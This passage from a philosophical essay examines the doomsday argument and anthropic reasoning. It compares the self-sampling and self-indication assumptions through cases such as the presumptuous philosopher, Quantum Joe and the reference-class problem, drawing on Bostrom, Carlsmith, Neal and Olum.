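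Even under SSA, the shift can disappear if there are other civilizations. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (2002), the next chapter of the book, Bostrom supposes that you know of a million species with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. You don't know which kind humanity is. A random observer is 1,000 times more likely to belong to a given species if it is one of the large ones, so finding that you are human favours a large humanity by a factor of 1,000. Finding that you are among the first 200 billion members of your species favours a small humanity by the same factor, so the two cancel and leave the ordinary odds. If you don't know what proportion of alien species are small, the argument still has some effect, because your early position is evidence that the proportion is high.

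Olum finds it very strange that our prospects should depend on aliens who may be too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom replies that distant aliens do not alter the physical chance of a disaster, but that a person's beliefs about them should affect their credence in one, and that beliefs about distant places often bear on beliefs about nearby ones. This reply is fair for someone who already accepts SSA, but it means that anyone who uses the doomsday argument needs an opinion about extraterrestrial life.

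Bostrom does not accept SIA. He regards its cancelling of the doomsday argument as perhaps the best thing about it, but thinks that adopting it for that reason alone would beg the question. He also rejects the doomsday argument, by choosing a different reference class. Other writers disagree about whether the argument should include the factor of 1/N. Teruji Thomas rejects the argument using a principle about objective chance, while the method in Brewer, Lewis and Goodman's *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) keeps the factor. SIA cancels the shift from birth rank, but it does not cancel some arguments derived from the doomsday argument.

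### Objections that do not rely on SIA

Many people first object that they could not have been born at any other time. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, published in the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg argued that we are necessarily alive when we consider our place in history, which excludes people who live at other times from the pool. Bostrom answers that whoever asks the question at a given time must be alive then, but need not know what time it is. SSA also does not require that you could have been a sixteenth-century peasant. It assigns credences to your having one birth rank or another, and a person can be unsure which of several people they are without believing that they could have been somebody else. This answers the objection about identity, but premise 2 still lacks an argument.

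Sober (2003) treats the sampling assumptions behind Gott's and Leslie's versions as empirical claims, derives testable consequences from them, and concludes that both fail the tests. This is most damaging to Gott, who used his rule to predict how long walls and plays would last. A defender of the Carter–Leslie version can reply, with Bostrom, that SSA is about credences, not about a physical process.

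Another common objection is that we know far more about ourselves than our birth rank. Bostrom replies by returning to the urn. Ball number 7 is still a random sample after you have read its number, and would be even if you examined it atom by atom under a microscope. Extra facts about a sample make no difference unless they bear on the hypothesis. Similarly, if you did not know the populations of Sweden and the United States, learning that you were Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden was the larger country, and knowing your passport number and family tree would not weaken that evidence.

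But much of what we know bears on humanity's future. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, complains that the usual formulations leave this evidence out, and proposes a cleaner case in which the effect of a device depends on a digit of a physical constant. Northcott (2016), in *A dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, describes a case in which the argument's supporters must either believe in miracles or accept that strong ordinary evidence makes the argument irrelevant. A Bayesian can answer that such evidence belongs in the prior. With the totals used above, the argument shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000, which makes little difference to someone who starts with odds of a billion to one in favour of a long future.

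That answer is harder to accept when the possible future is larger. Lacki notes that for some hypotheses about civilizations spread across space, the factor exceeds 10^40. No realistic evidence could outweigh it, because there is always some chance, perhaps one in a billion, that the data are mistaken or fraudulent. If astronomers found a society that filled a galaxy, anyone applying the argument consistently would have to conclude that the astronomers had faked the discovery.

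The argument would have badly misled a Cro-Magnon, but that doesn't refute it, because any statistical method misleads people with unusual data. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, 90% of them will be right. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver tried to show that the argument does poorly for people in general. In their example, a population dies out after 1,000 people, and each person guesses that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. Then 501 are right and 499 are wrong, hardly better than a coin toss. Bostrom replies that they chose the tightest limit the argument would support at even odds. If each person guesses at most three times their rank instead, 667 are right. But these tallies count people within a single history. To decide which of two possible histories is real, a defender of SIA will count the people with your birth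 rank, and there is one in each.

Some of the debate concerns whether the doomsday argument requires knowing one's birth rank. This matters because one of Bostrom's complaints about SIA is that it raises the probability of populous worlds even for people who do not know their birth rank, and who therefore have nothing to cancel the increase. Monton tried to remove this asymmetry between SIA and the doomsday argument by constructing a version of the argument that works without knowledge of birth rank. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, replies that Monton's version implicitly relies on that knowledge.

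The SSA formula supports Bradley. If you have no idea of your birth rank and no other evidence about where in history you are, you are like someone in the dark in the jacket case, and SSA leaves your credences unchanged. But even a very rough idea of your rank is enough to produce the shift. If you learn only that you are among the first 200 billion humans, you learn something that had a probability of 1 on the smaller total and 1/1,000 on the larger, which gives the same factor of 1,000 as an exact rank. Any fact about yourself that only early humans could share will therefore also produce a shift, because it gives you a rough idea of your birth rank.

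A last objection concerns the prior. Benétreau-Dupin argues that if you know nothing about how many humans there will ever be (N), no single probability distribution represents your state of mind, and you should use a set of them. The proposed set contains priors proportional to 1/N^γ for every γ greater than 1. You update each one by Bayes' rule and make a prediction only if they all agree on it. Benétreau-Dupin concludes that they agree on no upper limit for N, because the 95% limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

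The formulas do not support this. With a likelihood of 1/N, the probability that N exceeds x is (r/x)^γ, so the 95% limit is r × 20^(1/γ). As γ approaches 1, this limit approaches 20r, which is the limit from Gott's prior, and for larger γ it is lower. The general idea does hold for a wider set of priors. If a prior is flat up to some ceiling M, the 95% limit is r × (M/r)^0.95, which rises without bound as M does, so a set containing all such priors yields no prediction.

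The proposal achieves much less against Carter and Leslie's argument, because each prior in the set still shifts in the same way. If your credence in a total of 200 billion people ranges from 1% to 50%, and the only alternative is 200 trillion, then it ranges from 91% to 99.9% once you account for your birth rank.

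## The presumptuous philosopher

SIA cancels the doomsday argument because it raises your credence in a large human population by the same factor that learning your birth rank lowers it. Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a case in which nothing reverses the increase.

The year is 2100, and physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. According to T1, the universe is finite and contains a trillion trillion observers (10^24). According to T2, it is finite but far bigger, and contains a trillion trillion trillion (10^36). Theoretical considerations favour neither. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will falsify one of them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely than T1.

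The philosopher has done the sum correctly. The prior odds are 1:1 and T2 has 10^12 times as many observers, so under SIA the odds are 10^12 to 1 in favour of T2. If the physicists run the experiment anyway and get a result that is 1,000 times more probable on T1, the odds are still a billion to one in favour of T2. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) points out that almost no experiment could change this philosopher's mind, since the chance that the experimenters were dishonest, careless or unlucky is surely much greater than one in a trillion. If an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong answer, a single run can shift the odds by a factor of only about a million. Two independent runs that both favoured T1 would raise the philosopher's confidence in T1 to only about 50%.

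Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, call this "something close to a reductio" of SIA.

### What the case requires

As in the jacket case, extra observers help a theory under SIA only if you might be one of them. T2 must therefore contain a trillion times as many people who have your evidence, or who were as likely as you to end up with it. A bigger universe of the same general kind meets this condition. You know you live on Earth but not where in the universe Earth is, and a trillion times as many planets means a trillion times as many places where someone could have your evidence.

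SIA favours a theory for having more observers only if you could be one of the extra observers. Neal considers the theory that bacteria, which outnumber humans on Earth by about 10^21 to one, are intelligent. You know that you are not a bacterium, so under SIA their numbers do not make the theory more probable. A larger universe must also contain more observers for SIA to favour it. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, compares a universe ten times as wide as the region we can observe, with galaxies throughout, to one a thousand times as wide, with galaxies in only a millionth of its volume. The wider universe has a million times the volume but the same number of observers, so SIA favours neither.

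The two theories must also have comparable priors, because prior odds of a trillion to one against T2 would make the final odds even. The philosopher must also not know how many observers, anywhere in the universe, came before him. Bostrom and Ćirković point out that knowing his birth rank among humans doesn't matter, because he can't infer anything about his rank among all observers from it. If he knew his rank among all observers, exactly one person would have that rank under each theory, so SIA would leave the odds at 1:1, as it does in the doomsday argument.

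### Olum's reply

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories are about equally likely before anyone counts observers. Suppose physicists agreed on a single theory in which universes of both sizes exist, and wanted to know which kind they were in. Almost all observers would be in the large ones, so everybody should agree with the philosopher. Olum holds that we should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones, and that the answer is therefore the same when only one of the universes exists.

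Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, also defends the philosopher's conclusion in some versions of the case, on the hypothesis that if two universes are equally plausible then both exist. But Bostrom's physicists are asking which of two theories is true, not which of two real universes they live in, so the extra observers may not exist anywhere. Someone who doubts that merely possible observers should count has no reason to treat the two questions alike.

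Olum also suggests that T1 and T2 might not have equal priors. Imagine a crank who believes that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist rejects the theory, but the chance that they are all mistaken is surely greater than 1 in 10^(10^100), so SIA would favor the crank's theory unless its prior were even smaller than that. Olum argues that we already reason this way about money. If a stranger promises you $10 tomorrow in return for a dollar today, you will probably refuse, which suggests that you put the chance of payment below 10%. If the stranger promises $10 million, you will still refuse, so you put that chance below one in ten million. Perhaps a theory of a very large universe is likewise improbable in proportion to the universe's size. The prior for T2 would then be a trillionth of the prior for T1, and SIA would bring the two back to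 even odds.

The analogy with the stranger is weak. Ćirković says he would hand over the dollar if nothing else about the stranger were suspicious, and suggests replacing the stranger with a slot machine, which has no motive to lie. He would be more willing to put a dollar into a machine that advertised a prize of $1 million than into one that advertised $10. Large promises are suspicious mostly because of what we know about the people who make them, and we know nothing comparable about universes.

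Bostrom and Ćirković argue that nothing else justifies the penalty. Occam's razor counts against unnecessary assumptions, not large amounts of matter, and cosmologists readily propose enormous or infinite universes. In any case, the story is set up so that theoretical considerations support T1 and T2 equally, and SIA should give a sensible answer in that situation even if it never arises.

They also change the case so that a penalty on size cannot help. In 2200, physicists have replaced T1 and T2 with T3 and T4, which agree about the size of the universe. Observers are a trillion times more densely spread on T4 than on T3, but on both theories civilizations are too far apart for us to expect to see another. The philosopher, who is still alive, bets the physicists $10,000 to their $1,000 that T4 is true, and loses when an experiment favors T3. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of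 being misleading, so his credence in T3 is still only one in a million, and he accepts the same bet on a second experiment.

Olum could respond by penalizing theories for their number of observers instead of the size of the universe, but this would undo SIA. If N is the number of observers in a world, and n the number in your situation, the penalty divides the prior by N, and SIA then multiplies it by n. The result is P(w) × n/N, which is the formula for SSA with a reference class of all observers, so the doomsday argument would return. A penalty on size avoids that, because humanity's future population can vary without changing the size of the universe, but it doesn't answer the objection from the bets about T3 and T4.

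### Accepting the result

Carlsmith fairly objects that the story about the bets is rigged. If SIA is correct, the philosopher had only about one chance in a million of losing the first bet, nearly all of it from the risk of a misleading experiment. The story is like one in which a man bets that his neighbour will not win the lottery, and the neighbour wins. An improbable loss does not show that the odds were wrong. But this objection does not make the philosopher's confidence any easier to accept, and Carlsmith grants that the case is a very bad result for SIA.

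He suggests that we should consider accepting it anyway, because SIA is simple, needs no reference class, and doesn't change our ordinary estimates of extinction risk. He compares this to accepting the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. Few philosophers like this conclusion, but it follows from adding up the value of everyone's life, and some theories that avoid it have consequences that look worse.

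SIA also gives Sleeping Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads, which many people find right, and it uses the same reasoning as the presumptuous philosopher. Beauty doubles the weight of tails because tails would give her two wakings instead of one. If tails gave her a trillion wakings, she would multiply its weight by a trillion. Anyone who accepts the factor of two needs a reason to stop before a trillion, and discomfort with large numbers is a weak one. I think this is the most persuasive part of Carlsmith's defence. The rest depends on a comparison with SSA, and would be much weaker if someone found a third rule that had the same advantages but didn't lead to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

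A more modest reply is that nobody should be certain of SIA, so nobody should be as confident as the philosopher. Someone who gave SIA and SSA equal weight and averaged their answers would have a credence of about 3/4 in T2 and would want the experiment to go ahead. That is good advice for the philosopher, but it does not defend SIA, because it depends on allowing that SIA may be wrong.

### The philosopher who prefers a small universe

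A small change to the case makes SSA the presumptuous rule. In Carlsmith's version, both theories place Earth at the exact centre of a finite sphere of space. The sphere is larger on T2 and contains a trillion times as many observers, but everyone away from the centre can tell that they are. Since you know that you are at the centre, you cannot be one of the extra observers on T2, so under SIA you should wait for the experiment. Under SSA, if the reference class contains all observers, the share in your situation is a trillion times smaller on T2. An SSA philosopher would therefore tell the physicists that T1 is almost certainly true, and evidence of 1,000 to 1 for T2 would still leave odds of a billion to one against it.

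| | You could be any of the observers | You know you are at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10^12 to 1 for T2 | 1:1 |
| SSA | 1:1 | 10^12 to 1 for T1 |

Katja Grace draws the same parallel between the two rules in *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher*. Haggstrom (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, uses time instead of space. In his version, humanity has established that it is alone in the universe and has removed every risk of premature extinction, so civilization will last until the end of time. T1 and T2 now differ over how long that will be, and the totals are again 10^24 and 10^36 observers. A philosopher who accepts SSA says that T1 is about a trillion times more likely. This is the doomsday argument applied to a question of physics, with no risk of extinction involved. Haggstrom notes that if each philosopher were given the other's case, neither would want to adjust the physicists'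 odds, and concludes that the two cases together give no reason to prefer either rule.

Under SSA with a reference class of all intelligent beings, you should also divide the odds that bacteria are intelligent by 10^21, because if they were, you would almost certainly have been a bacterium. Few people will object to the conclusion, but this is an odd way to reach it.

The table shows the same pattern as the jacket case. Under either rule, learning that you are at the centre multiplies the odds on T1 by a trillion, so neither rule can give moderate odds both before and after you learn it. Bostrom's original case therefore cannot, by itself, favour SSA over SIA.

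Bostrom and Ćirković accept that SSA has counterintuitive consequences if everyone is in the reference class, but say that those of SIA "seem just as bad". Their solution, which Bostrom also suggested for the coin-toss cases, is to make the reference class depend on what a person knows at the time. If your class contains only people who know they are at the centre, everyone in it is in your situation on both theories, so SSA leaves the odds at 1:1. This removes the presumption, but it requires a reason for defining the class so narrowly.

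### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal proposes replacing both rules with full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which means conditioning on everything you know except the indexical fact that you are the one who knows it.

To apply it, you start with your credences in the competing theories on ordinary scientific grounds. For each theory, you then work out the probability that someone with exactly your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, exists somewhere in the universe. Finally, you update your credences by Bayes' rule on the fact that such a person exists.

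The details that seem irrelevant are essential. In one of Neal's examples, you are a subject in an experiment with between 1 and 20 participants, with each number equally likely. Every participant tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that somebody got this sequence, a group of 20 becomes about seven times as likely as a group of one. But you also know that this person has your age, hair colour, schooling and opinion of rice pudding. Each participant had only a minute chance of matching that description and getting those tosses, so a group of 20 is almost exactly 20 times as likely as a group of one to include someone who did. Conditioning on everything you know therefore makes a group of 20 almost exactly 20 times as likely as a group of one. You would get the same answer by reasoning that you were 20 times as likely to be recruited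 for the larger group.

In general, suppose a world contains N observers and each has an independent chance ε of having your exact memories. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If εN is much smaller than 1, this is very close to εN, so a theory with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. Under SIA, the weight is the expected number of people with your memories, which is always εN. The two methods therefore agree as long as a duplicate of you is very unlikely.

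Neal estimates how large the universe would have to be to make a duplicate likely. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons. Even if each stored only one bit, there would be about 10 to the power 30 billion possible sets of memories. On generous assumptions, the observable universe might contain 10^42 observers over its history. Both that number and T2's 10^36 observers are far too small to make a duplicate likely. In Bostrom's case, FNC therefore favours T2 by a trillion to one, exactly as SIA does.

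FNC and SIA can give different answers in a small world if it contains perfect copies. Neal gives Sleeping Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads because her two wakings would never be quite the same. For example, a fly on the wall might crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. If the coin lands tails, the two wakings therefore provide two chances for someone to have exactly her current experience. If the wakings were identical in every detail, someone would be certain to have that experience whichever way the coin landed, so FNC would give 1/2 while SIA would still give 1/3.

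### Denser universes and bigger ones

FNC does not avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem, so Neal has to defend the conclusion or explain it away. His defence depends on whether the theories disagree about the density of observers or the size of the universe.

Neal's example for density is a theory that the astronomer L. S. Marochnik published in 1983. According to this theory, Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose that this region contains 1% of the stars, and that a rival theory, on which planets form everywhere, is equally plausible. Under SIA or FNC, the odds are 100:1 against Marochnik until you find out where the Sun is. If it is in the special region, the odds return to 1:1. Under SSA, the odds start at 1:1, and the same discovery moves them to 100:1 in Marochnik's favour. John Leslie objected that under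 SIA the theory gets no credit for a successful prediction, and Olum admits that the result is counterintuitive.

Neal then imagines that a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun. If they learned that the Sun has an inhabited planet, they would count this as 100 to 1 evidence against Marochnik's theory, since on that theory most stars have no such planet. If they then learned that the Sun is in the special region, where both theories allow planets, they would return to odds of 1:1. Similarly, finding a fish in an acidic lake does not show a biologist that the fish lives only in acidic lakes. Once we have talked to the star-beings, we have the same evidence as they do, so it would be strange for us to disagree with them. Their answers match those of SIA and FNC.

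A supporter of SSA can restore agreement by putting humans and star-beings into one reference class. But the star-beings must then start with odds of 100:1 in favour of Marochnik's theory, only because it makes planet-dwellers rarer and so makes it less surprising to be a star-being. This is the same reasoning as in the doomsday argument, so Neal's example won't persuade someone who accepts such reasoning, but it undercuts the claim that SIA's answer about density is obviously absurd.

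The argument is less reassuring when the factor is larger. Suppose you have calculated from Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets. A hasty calculation from Einstein's theory gives a billion, and after allowing for mistakes you think the two figures are equally likely. FNC then makes the larger figure a million times more likely than the smaller one, even though you haven't checked your calculations. Neal answers that in reality we have evidence against very high densities of observers, because we have met no aliens. If observers can't be too common, and many things could make them fairly common, FNC doesn't favor any one of those things so heavily.

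Neither defence works when the theories disagree about size. A bigger universe would also contain more star-beings, so they would reach the same extreme conclusion as the philosopher and find it just as hard to believe. Neal instead doubts that we have any sound basis for the priors. Evolution and experience may have given us reasonable expectations about where eels spawn, but not about whether space is shaped like a sphere or a torus. If the torus had to be a trillion times larger, equal priors for the two shapes would be as arbitrary as a prior that exactly cancelled the difference.

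Neal also points out that supporters of the smaller theory, T1, could add a trillion similar universes to it. Suppose you thought this expanded version of T1 only 1% as likely as T2 before counting observers. Both would contain 10^36 observers, so SIA and FNC would leave the odds at 100:1 in favour of T2, and your credence in T1's physics would be about 1%, not one in a trillion. A result that was 1,000 times more probable on T1's physics would then make it more likely than T2's, so the experiment could still be worth doing. Bostrom excludes the expanded version by stipulating that only two theories remain, but real physicists could seldom exclude it with trillion-to-one confidence.

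### When duplicates are likely

FNC and SIA give different results once the universe is big enough to contain other people with exactly your memories. If the expected number of such people rises from 1 to 2, SIA doubles a theory's weight, but FNC raises it only in proportion to the probability that at least one exists, which goes from about 63% to 86%. A rise from 10 to 20 makes almost no further difference under FNC. The advantage FNC gives to populous universes therefore levels off, but only after reaching factors of up to about 10 to the power 30 billion. An infinite universe would get a very large but finite advantage over a small one.

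The same levelling-off prevents anyone who uses FNC from learning from evidence. In a universe that large, someone with all your memories, including the memory of reading 2.7 kelvin off an instrument, almost certainly exists whether the true temperature is 2.7 or 3.1. Both theories then give your evidence a probability of about 1, and the problem of freak observers returns. Neal recognizes this and recommends ignoring infinite universes for now, because our knowledge is finite and whether the universe is infinite or just unimaginably vast probably doesn't matter to local questions. But FNC also fails in a large enough finite universe, and Bostrom's argument for a rule about self-locating evidence began with such universes.

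## Which observers belong in the reference class

Under SSA, your credence depends on what share of the reference class is in your situation, so you can't apply the rule until you decide who is in the class. In the jacket case, it seemed harmless to include everyone in the rooms. The choice is harder when the number of future observers depends on a future event, because SSA can then seem to give people power over chance events.

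### Quantum Joe and the boulder

*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) describes an amateur scientist, Joe, who has discovered that he is the only observer there has ever been. Joe builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a physical chance of one in ten. He connects it to a machine. If the digit is 0, the machine will destroy itself and nobody else will ever live. Otherwise, it will make ten thousand clones of him. How confident should Joe be that he will get a 0?

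Suppose his reference class contains all observers. He knows that he is the first, so exactly one person is in his situation whatever happens. The SSA weights are

for a 0: 1/10 × 1/1,

for any other digit: 9/10 × 1/10,001.

The odds are 10,001 to 9 in favour of a 0, a credence of 99.9%, although Joe knows the physical chance is 10%. He could become just as confident of any other digit by rewiring the machine.

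Carlsmith's version makes the appearance of control more obvious. You are the only person in the world, and a boulder is rolling towards a puppy that you cannot reach. You have a button that creates a trillion people, and you firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. Suppose the ordinary evidence puts the chance of a swerve at one in a million. If the boulder swerves, you will be the whole reference class, and if it doesn't, you will be about a trillionth of it. The odds are therefore a million to one in favour of a swerve.

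Bostrom describes two similar cases. In the first, Adam resolves to have a child, and through that child billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. He then waits confidently for the deer. In the second, a world government called UN++ learns that a dangerous gamma-ray burst is 90% likely. It resolves to build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who ever live if the burst happens. If the colonies would multiply that number by a thousand, UN++'s credence in the burst should fall below 1%.

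In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom argues that these results are less damaging than they look. Joe does not violate the Principal Principle, because his position as the first observer is relevant information beyond the known chance. Nor does SSA imply that Adam controls deer. His resolution is a sign that a deer will come without being the cause, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. We also know that many people were born after the first humans, so we can say that if Adam had tried the trick, no deer would have come, even though he would have been rational to expect one. Any rule of probability misleads people in very unusual positions, such as being the first two of billions of people.

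This defence answers the charge of psychokinesis, but Adam must still use his own credences to decide whether to go hunting. Bostrom finds the advice to Adam and Joe deeply counterintuitive even after the defence, and treats that as a reason not to apply SSA to a class of all observers.

The results also require you to be almost certain that you will keep your resolution. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that you would fail to press the button after the boulder hit the puppy. That outcome involves no extra people, so its weight is about one in a thousand, compared with one in a million for a swerve. Under SSA, you should now expect that the boulder will hit the puppy and you won't press the button. Bostrom reports Ćirković's suggestion that such doubts make the cases somewhat less troubling, but suspects that realistic numbers only make the strangeness harder to see. The calculation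 supports Bostrom, because although you no longer expect a swerve, you are 99.9% sure you will break a resolution that, on ordinary evidence, you were 99.9% likely to keep.

Under SIA, nobody in these stories should expect anything unusual. One person is in Joe's situation whatever digit comes up, so his credence in a 0 is 10%. A trillion strangers don't change your credence that the boulder will swerve, because you know you are not one of them. To make trouble for SIA, Carlsmith makes the extra people copies of you. You build a machine that will make a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room, if the boulder swerves. Then you walk into a sealed white room yourself.

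Before you go in, only one person is in your situation whether or not the boulder swerves, so you should expect it to hit the puppy. Once you are inside, a trillion people are in your situation if it swerved and only one if it did not, so the odds are about a million to one that it swerved. If somebody kills all but one of the people in the rooms before opening the doors, the survivor should go back to expecting a dead puppy. Under SIA, Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads changes in the same way, from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 when she wakes, and back to 1/2 on Wednesday when the experiment is over.

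So under SIA, you can know in advance that you will soon be confident of something you now think is false. This is a real problem for SIA, but Carlsmith reasonably considers it smaller than the problem for SSA. Someone who accepts SSA with a broad reference class would pay for the button, expecting it to save the puppy, while someone who accepts SIA has no such reason to pay for the copying machine, because they don't expect it to work when deciding whether to pay.

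### A class that changes with the moment

Bostrom's solution is to let each observer-moment have its own reference class. He had already used this idea in the case of the man who sees that his beard is black. It allows the man's credence in heads to be 1/2 both in the dark and in the light.

One objection is that this violates Bayes' rule, since the man has learned something that was more likely on tails. *Observation Selection Theory* answers that he has also lost information. In the dark he knew "this moment is one that does not know its beard colour", and in the light that is no longer true of him. Bayes' rule is for revising a credence when you gain evidence and everything else stays the same. If the man's self-locating information has changed in other ways, he need not simply update the credences he had in the dark. Bostrom claims only that this makes different classes permissible, not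 compulsory.

He puts the idea into a formula called the Observation Equation. Each possible observer-moment s, in a world w, gets the weight

P(w) / (number of moments in w that belong to the reference class of s).

Your credence in a hypothesis is the total weight of the observer-moments that have your evidence and for which the hypothesis is true, divided by the total weight of all observer-moments that have your evidence. This formula is SSA applied to observer-moments, with the choice of reference class left open.

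If Joe's class includes his clones, the formula gives 99.9% again. But the clones will know they are clones, and so that the digit was not 0. If that difference puts them in another class, Joe is the only member of his class whatever the digit is, and his credence in a 0 is 10%. Narrowing the class in the same way means that Adam should no longer expect deer, the puppy should be expected to die, and people alive today no longer count as improbably early humans. Bostrom also avoids SIA, because the man in the dark still has a credence of 1/2 in heads. Bostrom aims to keep ordinary odds in every case where either rule gives extreme ones.

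Pereira calls this defence ad hoc. If knowing the date separates you from people in other centuries, the cut-offs look arbitrary. One could also put every distinct thought in its own class, which would make this kind of reasoning useless. He also cites a thought experiment from John Leslie in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 people receive them in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century it is. You should surely bet on the later one, since 5,000 of the 5,003 emerald owners would win that bet. This shows that people living at different times can belong to the same class. But as Pereira notes, the emerald owners don't know their century and we do, so Bostrom can accept the example and still exclude future people from our class.

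### The narrowest class

The least arbitrary reference class would include only people in exactly your epistemic situation. N, the size of the class, would then equal n, the number of people in your situation, so n/N in the SSA formula would always be 1. Any world with at least one such person would keep its full prior.

Carlsmith's equal-numbers case shows the problem with the narrowest reference class, which includes only people with your exact evidence. God tosses a fair coin and creates a million people however it lands. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails one gets red and the rest get blue. You see that your jacket is red. If everyone is in the class, the share with red jackets is 1 on heads and one in a million on tails, so you should be almost certain of heads. SIA gives the same odds. With the narrowest class, your credence stays at 1/2 because someone would see a red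 jacket either way.

The narrowest reference class, which contains only observers with exactly your evidence, blocks an inference that scientists need. In a big universe, some freak observers will read 2.7 kelvin off an instrument whatever the temperature of the microwave background. If your class contains only people who got that reading, you can't use it as evidence about the temperature. Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) fails for the same reason, since both approaches amount to conditioning on the fact that somebody has your evidence.

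Bostrom rejects the narrowest class on this ground, but in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he points out that a slightly wider class is enough for cosmology. Suppose your class also includes people whose readings differ a little from yours. If the true value is 2.7, competent astronomers' readings cluster tightly around it. If it is 3.1, nearly everyone who reads something close to 2.7 is deluded, and their readings are scattered. So a much larger share of the class has exactly your reading if the true value is 2.7.

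Carlsmith argues that Bostrom still cannot justify both of the answers he wants. In the original jacket case, tails adds a million people in blue and heads adds nobody. Bostrom wants a credence of 1/2 after you see red, and he gets it by restricting the class to people who know that their jackets are red. In the equal-numbers case, the same class also gives 1/2, but Bostrom wants near-certainty of heads. This case differs from the original only in having 999,999 more people in red on heads and one fewer in blue on tails. Using a narrow class for the original case and a broad class for this one would mean choosing the class to fit the answer.

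Bostrom tentatively suggests that your reference class should contain the people who are applying the same rule of reasoning as you, which might explain the difference. Someone who already knows how the coin landed isn't applying a rule to an open question, so you could leave them out. An astronomer who reads 3.1 would stay in, because that reading doesn't prove that the true value is 3.1. Bostrom admits that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule, and that you need credences to work out which rule would do best.

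Even if he solved those problems, the idea would make credences jump for trivial reasons. In the original jacket case, a blue jacket proves that the coin landed tails, so people in blue are excluded and your credence in heads is 1/2 when you see red. If God also creates one person in blue on heads, blue no longer proves tails, and everyone in blue rejoins the class. People in red then make up half of the class on heads and about one in a million on tails, so your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 99.9998%. The idea also fails to help with Carlsmith's equal-numbers case, because everyone in blue there knows that the coin landed tails.

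### Humans, observers and everything else

In the doomsday argument, the reference class is usually all humans. Carlsmith asks why it should not be all members of the genus *Homo*, all primates, all minds of roughly human intelligence, or all people who share his values. One could answer that you could not have been anything but a human. Predictions about the cosmos would then depend on disputed claims about a person's essence, and Bostrom does not want SSA to rely on such claims either. Neal notes that it is also unclear when the human species began, and that moving its boundaries could easily change the doomsday probabilities by a factor of ten. He also asks why the unit should be an individual, since people have worked out the doomsday argument together over many years. If the unit were an intellectual community, the number of future births would not in itself matter.

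Excluding other species also affects the conclusion. The doomsday shift can disappear if there are many long-lived alien civilizations and your reference class includes their members. If the class is defined to include only humans, those civilizations can't reduce the shift, so its size depends partly on a choice that nobody has justified.

A class of all observers is less arbitrary, and Carlsmith thinks it is the best choice for anyone who accepts SSA, but it is hard to decide what counts as an observer. In Olum's example, people occupy rooms 1 to 10 however a coin lands, and chimpanzees occupy the remaining rooms if it lands tails. You are a person, so you know you are in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, you should be nearly certain of heads. If they are not, perhaps because they can't understand philosophical arguments, your credence should be 1/2.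 Your credence in heads therefore depends on how clever chimpanzees are, even though you already know you aren't one.

Including animals in the reference class can change SSA's answer even when their number doesn't depend on the coin. In Carlsmith's example, God creates one person in a white room on heads and two on tails, and a million chimpanzees live in the jungle either way. If the class excludes the chimpanzees, SSA gives a credence of 1/2 in heads. If it includes them, people in white rooms make up one in 1,000,001 of the class on heads and two in 1,000,002 on tails, so your credence in heads falls to almost exactly 1/3.

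Sleeping Beauty's answer changes in the same way. It is 1/2 if her class contains only the wakings at which she doesn't know the day. Suppose instead that it contains all her moments and that no other observers ever exist. On heads she has three moments: Sunday, Monday morning, and Monday afternoon, after someone has told her the day. Tails adds one on Tuesday. Her evidence on waking matches one of the three moments on heads and two of the four on tails, so her credence in heads is 2/5. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* shows that this credence approaches 1/3 if her class also includes a great many people outside the experiment. Bostrom presents this as a way to reconcile the usual answers of 1/2 and 1/3, but it also means that when her class includes outsiders, her credence in heads depends on how many of them there are.

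SSA also favours solipsism when the reference class is all observers. You are the whole class if you are the only observer there has ever been, but only one part in 100 billion if there have been 100 billion people. Carlsmith points out that SSA therefore multiplies the odds on solipsism by 100 billion. To still believe that other people exist after that update, you would need to have started out extraordinarily confident that they do.

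The reference class could even include everything. SSA already requires the class to contain beings you know you are not, so Carlsmith asks why the class should leave out rocks, electrons or the object made up of the moon and his nose. Including everything removes most of the paradoxes. If nearly all the members of the class are electrons, a trillion extra people hardly change its size, so the boulder rolls on and Joe's credence in a 0 is 10%. The doomsday shift disappears for the same reason. But SSA would now penalize any theory that added particles without adding people like you. If one theory of dark matter required a trillion times as many particles as another, you could reject it because, if it were true, you would probably have been a particle. There is also no agreed way to count things, so the class has no definite size.

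### Reference classes and priors

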